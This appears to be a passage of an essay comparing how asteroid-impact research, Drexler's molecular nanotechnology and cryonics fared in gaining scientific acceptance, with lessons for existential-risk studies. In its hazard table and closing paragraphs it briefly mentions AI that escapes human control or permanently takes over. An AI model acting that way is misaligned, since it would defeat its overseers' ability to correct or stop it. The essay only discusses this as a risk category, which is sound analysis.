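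The geologist Gene Shoemaker led a workshop on future impacts in 1981. According to Chapman's *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), the public first heard of its work in 1989, when Chapman and the NASA scientist David Morrison published a popular book. That March, an asteroid passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. NASA's *Chapter 1*, the introduction to a later report on the hazard, includes this near miss among the events that led Congress to act.

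In 1991 the House science committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids faster, and how to deflect or destroy them. The committee accepted that an impact was very unlikely but thought it "only prudent" to prepare (directive reprinted in Morrison 1999, *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*). Fewer than a dozen full-time-equivalent staff were searching worldwide at the time, according to NASA's *Chapter 4*.

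*The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992) reported the results of the first study. Even the name came from a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The plan called for six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10–15 million a year to run (Landis, Johnson and Fast, *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*). The workshop estimated in its summary (NASA, *Chapter 9*) that this network could find nearly all large Earth-crossing asteroids in about 25 years, instead of several centuries. The whole 25-year survey would have cost $300–425 million.

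Astronomers could also put a number on the danger. Chapman thought that an asteroid about a mile wide, big enough to ruin harvests worldwide and kill billions of people, hit the Earth once every few hundred thousand years. If the interval is 300,000 years and an impact kills a quarter of humanity, someone who lives for 75 years has a chance of dying in one of

75 × 1/300,000 × 1/4 = 1 in 16,000.

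Chapman and Morrison's published estimate of an American's chance of dying in an asteroid impact was 1 in 20,000, the same as their figure for a passenger plane crash. Congress could compare that risk with other dangers it already spent money to reduce.

Despite the numbers, people laughed at the idea of looking for these objects. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes an article in which Don Yeomans of NASA remembered a "giggle factor" whenever somebody suggested it. George Brown, the committee's chairman, admitted at a 1993 hearing that no asteroid had ever killed any of his colleagues' constituents. NASA already had the 1992 report, but Chapman says little came of it.

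In 1993 Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into pieces. The pieces hit Jupiter in July 1994 and left scars as large as the Earth, which amateur astronomers could see through their own telescopes. Brown's committee responded by ordering a catalogue, to be completed within ten years, of every asteroid and comet over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. A NASA committee under Shoemaker then produced a much cheaper plan. It needed two new telescopes and about $60 million over 15 years, not counting help from the Air Force and other countries.

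In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within a decade. NASA could not afford a new network of telescopes, so astronomers refurbished old ones that few people were using. They met the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

### How complete the survey is

The most recent breakdown by size comes from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025):

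| Diameter | Goal | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1 km | 90% by 2008 | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 90% by 2020 | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed by checking how often they find the same ones again. If a new search finds 100 large asteroids and 90 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue probably contains about 90% of all large asteroids. The real calculation is harder, because an asteroid that is dark or has an orbit that makes it hard to see is easy to miss both times.

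These estimates have changed a great deal. In 1998 Chapman told Congress that there were at least 2,000 asteroids over a kilometre wide and that astronomers had found about 12% of them. Astronomy (2025) reports that a NASA specialist now puts the share known in 1998 at about 20%. NASA's 2025 figures imply a total of about 924. The 874 now in the catalogue would be only 44% of 2,000, so the survey's success is due partly to better telescopes and partly to a lower estimate of the total.

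Congress added the 140-metre goal in 2005, and NASA is far behind on it. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that about 40% of the asteroids it covers had been found, according to The Washington Times (2026). NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily from the ground. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) says that a funding shortage raised the telescope's expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. The telescope would then need 10 to 12 years to meet the goal, which means NASA would reach it between 2038 and 2040, about two decades late.

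An asteroid 140 metres wide could destroy a city but would not threaten civilisation, so astronomers have nearly finished the part of the survey that matters most for existential risk. The main exception is long-period comets, which can arrive with little warning. An abstract summarising the 1992 workshop, also titled *The Spaceguard Survey*, estimated that near-Earth asteroids and short-period comets make up about 90% of the objects that might hit us. Most of the rest are long-period comets.

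### Planetary defence becomes part of NASA

NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office runs the search, issues warnings, leads the government's planning for an impact and tests ways of preventing one. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft, DART, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened its orbital period of nearly 12 hours by about 33 minutes. A European spacecraft, Hera, reached the pair in November 2026, and its first images show that the impact flattened one face of Dimorphos and left a crater the size of a stadium (ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026)).

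A small push can deflect an asteroid if it comes early enough. By a rough estimate that ignores the details of orbital motion, changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second moves it about 6,300 kilometres off course in ten years, roughly the Earth's radius. A deflection mission therefore depends on the catalogue of known asteroids for its warning time. NASA still has no spacecraft ready for such a mission.

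Planetary defence also suited the astronomers who did it. Searching for dangerous asteroids was still astronomy, done with familiar instruments, and every discovery was useful to colleagues who studied the origin of the planets. The task was also finite. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well enough, they can usually rule out an impact for a century or more, and NASA can show Congress what percentage of the search is left. Warnings about asteroids are also easier to settle than most warnings in existential risk studies. For example, ESA's *Newsletter April 2026* (2026) reported that new measurements had ruled out a possible collision between the asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Moon in 2032.

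Quick measurement also limits the damage from mistakes. In March 1998 newspapers around the world reported that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and astronomers withdrew the warning the next day. Chapman told Congress that observations good enough to rule out the impact had been online for more than two months, but hardly anyone had a paid job checking them. The false alarm was embarrassing but also a good argument for hiring more people and agreeing on a public scale for rating such warnings.

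Acceptance did not immediately bring much money. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history, says the agency was still spending less than $4 million a year on the search in 2009. Good evidence and a patient congressman had got the search started, but most of the later growth came from the Obama administration's plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. The plan never got very far, but it raised spending to $40 million in 2014. By 2022 NASA was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defence, including missions.

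Asteroid defence also had something to offer the military, since it could use missiles in a way that volcanology could not. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007) linked asteroid research to the legitimisation of war in space. Chapman's testimony shows why this concern was reasonable. He suggested reusing mothballed Air Force telescopes and said that a bomb exploded in the right place could push an asteroid off course.

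### Eric Drexler and the chemists

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published a short technical paper on molecular engineering in 1981, but his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made him famous. He described "assemblers", tiny machines that would bond atoms with great precision and could build almost anything physically possible, including copies of themselves. He warned that uncontrolled copies might consume the natural world. He did not publish a detailed technical account until 1992. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* reports that some people called Drexler "crazy" when they first heard the idea, though Al Gore's Senate subcommittee listened to him.

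Muehlhauser thinks this order of events may have hurt the field. Chemists saw an idea with no compelling scientific support get more attention than their own work, and some wrongly assumed that it was also well funded. Drexler's supporters made matters worse by speaking dismissively of established science. The hostility developed over time. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, once called himself a fan of Drexler but later became his leading critic.

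In 2000 the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and in 2003 Congress passed an act to expand its funding. Spending was due to exceed $1 billion a year by 2008, mostly on chemistry and materials science. An earlier version of the bill called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's proposal, was technically possible. In the final version, Congress limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists could already carry out, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures.

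The New Atlantis (2004) blamed the change on an industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance. One of the group's officials had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study, though its president mocked the suggestion of a conspiracy and called the ideas of Drexler and his supporters "comic relief". The magazine sympathised with Drexler, but the admission is strong evidence because it came from his opponents. The change mattered less than his supporters feared, since the National Research Council's 2006 study considered his proposals anyway. It found that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would work, and recommended experiments.

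The evidence for another story is much weaker, because it comes from one unnamed source. *National Nanotechnology 'Disarmament' Initiative* (2004), a post on the blog Nanobot, reported that an official of the federal programme had tried and failed to have Drexler uninvited from a university conference on nanotechnology.

This was boundary work with a large budget at stake. The New Atlantis argued that politicians had voted for the money because they believed in Drexler's revolution, and quoted a congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". If so, Drexler's popular success helped fund research by people who wanted nothing to do with him. They had a practical reason to keep their distance, since talk of runaway machines might lead to a ban. Environmental activists were already worried, and some critics wanted to stop all nanotechnology research.

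Smalley and Drexler debated assemblers in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley's main objections were that an assembler's "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to release an atom in the right place. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers. They would guide reactive molecules into position, much as ribosomes do when they build proteins to order in living cells. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and make a limited range of materials, so they are poor evidence that a machine could build almost anything. He also accused Drexler of scaring children.

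Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied this exchange as boundary work by both men. They argue that magazines such as *Chemical & Engineering News* also contributed to it, because a fight attracts readers. Editors presented a complicated set of uncertainties as a choice between two extreme positions. Policymakers and other scientists then treated the debate as a summary of the evidence. A *Wired* profile, quoted by Finney (2004) in *Wired article on Drexler*, later summed up Smalley's view as the claim that molecular assembly was impossible.

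### The cryobiologists' membership rules

Cryobiologists study how cold affects living things, and their work helps clinics freeze embryos and blood cells. This made them the scientists cryonicists most needed to recruit. But cryonicists had been freezing people since the 1960s and appearing in the press, long before they had done much science, and they too criticised the experts.

According to Muehlhauser's summary of an account by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists responded by repeatedly calling cryonicists frauds, and stopped only when the cryonicists threatened to sue. Within their professional societies, they passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and amended the bylaws to keep new cryonicists out. They threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged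 California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

Darwin was on the losing side, and Muehlhauser warns that the account may be biased. If it is accurate, the bylaws were the most unusual of these measures. A journal that rejects a bad paper can still accept a better one from the same person, but a membership rule excludes people however good their research is. Such a rule also forces a young cryobiologist who is curious about cryonics to choose between that interest and a career. The cryobiologists' motive was understandable, because people who confused the two subjects might think cryobiologists were selling immortality.

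Only about 250 people had been through the procedure by 2015, half a century after it began.

### Bad tactics or bad ideas

The simplest explanation for the failure of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology is that most scientists thought their central claims were wrong. Muehlhauser accepts that this may be the whole explanation, and is "very uncertain" whether the early publicity, the insults and the resulting exclusion made much difference. His doubt seems right, because both fields used the same bad tactics and had the same shortage of evidence, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor mattered.

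Asteroid research offers a better comparison. Its advocates also wrote popular books, though the technical workshop came first. At least one of them was also rude about researchers in a neighbouring field. In 1988 Luis Alvarez told *The New York Times* that palaeontologists were more like stamp collectors than good scientists. Many palaeontologists were furious, but their anger did not change the evidence of iridium in the clay. Conversely, cold fusion was rejected even though the scientists who announced it were established chemists.

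These examples suggest that tactics matter less when other scientists can check a claim. Nobody could build an assembler in 2003 to see whether Smalley was right, and a proper trial of cryonics would mean freezing patients and waiting perhaps a century, so chemists and cryobiologists had to rely more on their general knowledge and their opinion of the people making the claim. An advocate who has insulted such scientists, or who seems more interested in television than in experiments, gives them an easy reason to stop listening.

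The New Atlantis objected that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since his technical book appeared. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not oblige chemists to believe him. Scientists cannot refute every untested proposal, so they usually expect whoever makes one to produce some results first. Drexler's supporters could fairly answer that results cost money, and that the main funder had just tried to drop the question.

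### Existential risks hazard by hazard

Existential risk studies initially had closer ties to Drexler than to the astronomers. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, which hosted the talk that became Bostrom's 2002 paper, and he later worked at FHI. The first possible cause of extinction on Bostrom's list was the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. But the field covers many dangers, and some of them now resemble asteroids much more than nanotechnology, so it makes little sense to judge the respectability of the field as a whole.

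| Hazard | Evidence about how often it happens | Host science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids over 1 km | Craters, and a nearly complete catalogue | Astronomy |
| Volcanic super-eruptions | Ancient deposits, with some dispute over frequency | Volcanology |
| Natural pandemics | Many outbreaks, none close to killing everyone | Epidemiology |
| Extreme climate change | Modern measurements and traces of ancient climates | Climate science |
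| Nuclear war | Two bombs used in one war, and some near misses | Physics for the effects, political science for the causes |
| Engineered pandemics | Laboratory accidents, but few close precedents | Microbiology |
| AI that escapes human control | Tests and incidents involving current models, but no catastrophe | Computer science |
| A permanent world dictatorship | Dictatorships that lasted for decades, none of them global | Political science, which seldom studies this |

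Volcanic risk is the closest to asteroid risk, in that geologists can study old eruptions and already have jobs doing so. But they can declare a volcano safe for the next century far less confidently than astronomers can an asteroid, and nobody can deflect an eruption. A government that pays for monitoring would get some warning, but the work would have no end date.

Scientists can calculate the size of a nuclear explosion quite accurately, but no experiment can show how often leaders will decide to cause one. Engineered pandemics pose a further problem, because some of the most informative experiments would be dangerous to perform or publish. Researchers on either subject can have strong evidence for one step of an argument and still have to guess at the next.

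Even the asteroid case includes some guesswork. Astronomers know roughly how often a mile-wide object hits the Earth, but nobody has measured whether the survivors would rebuild. When Chapman, a planetary scientist, said that an impact might send us back to the Dark Ages, he was giving an informed opinion about society, a subject on which he had no special authority. Every claim that a disaster would be permanent needs a similar argument about whether society would recover, so no host science can supply the whole case for an existential risk.

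AI risk has moved furthest towards acceptance. Twenty years ago, the warnings resembled Drexler's because they concerned a machine nobody could build. Computer scientists began to take them seriously partly because of how safety researchers framed the problem, but also because companies built powerful AI systems that anyone could see working. Chemists would probably have become interested in assemblers too if somebody had made one. Experts disagree most about the claim that a future system might permanently take control, which still goes well beyond anything researchers have observed.

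The field could win acceptance more easily by studying only hazards that scientists can count, but those may not be the largest. Chapman put the chance of an impact big enough to cause mass extinction at one in a million this century. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten. Ord's number is an opinion and could easily be far off, but it would have to be 100,000 times too high for the two risks to be equal. Outsiders accept the danger from asteroids most readily, but the field has the least to add there because astronomers were searching for asteroids long before anyone founded an institute for existential risk.
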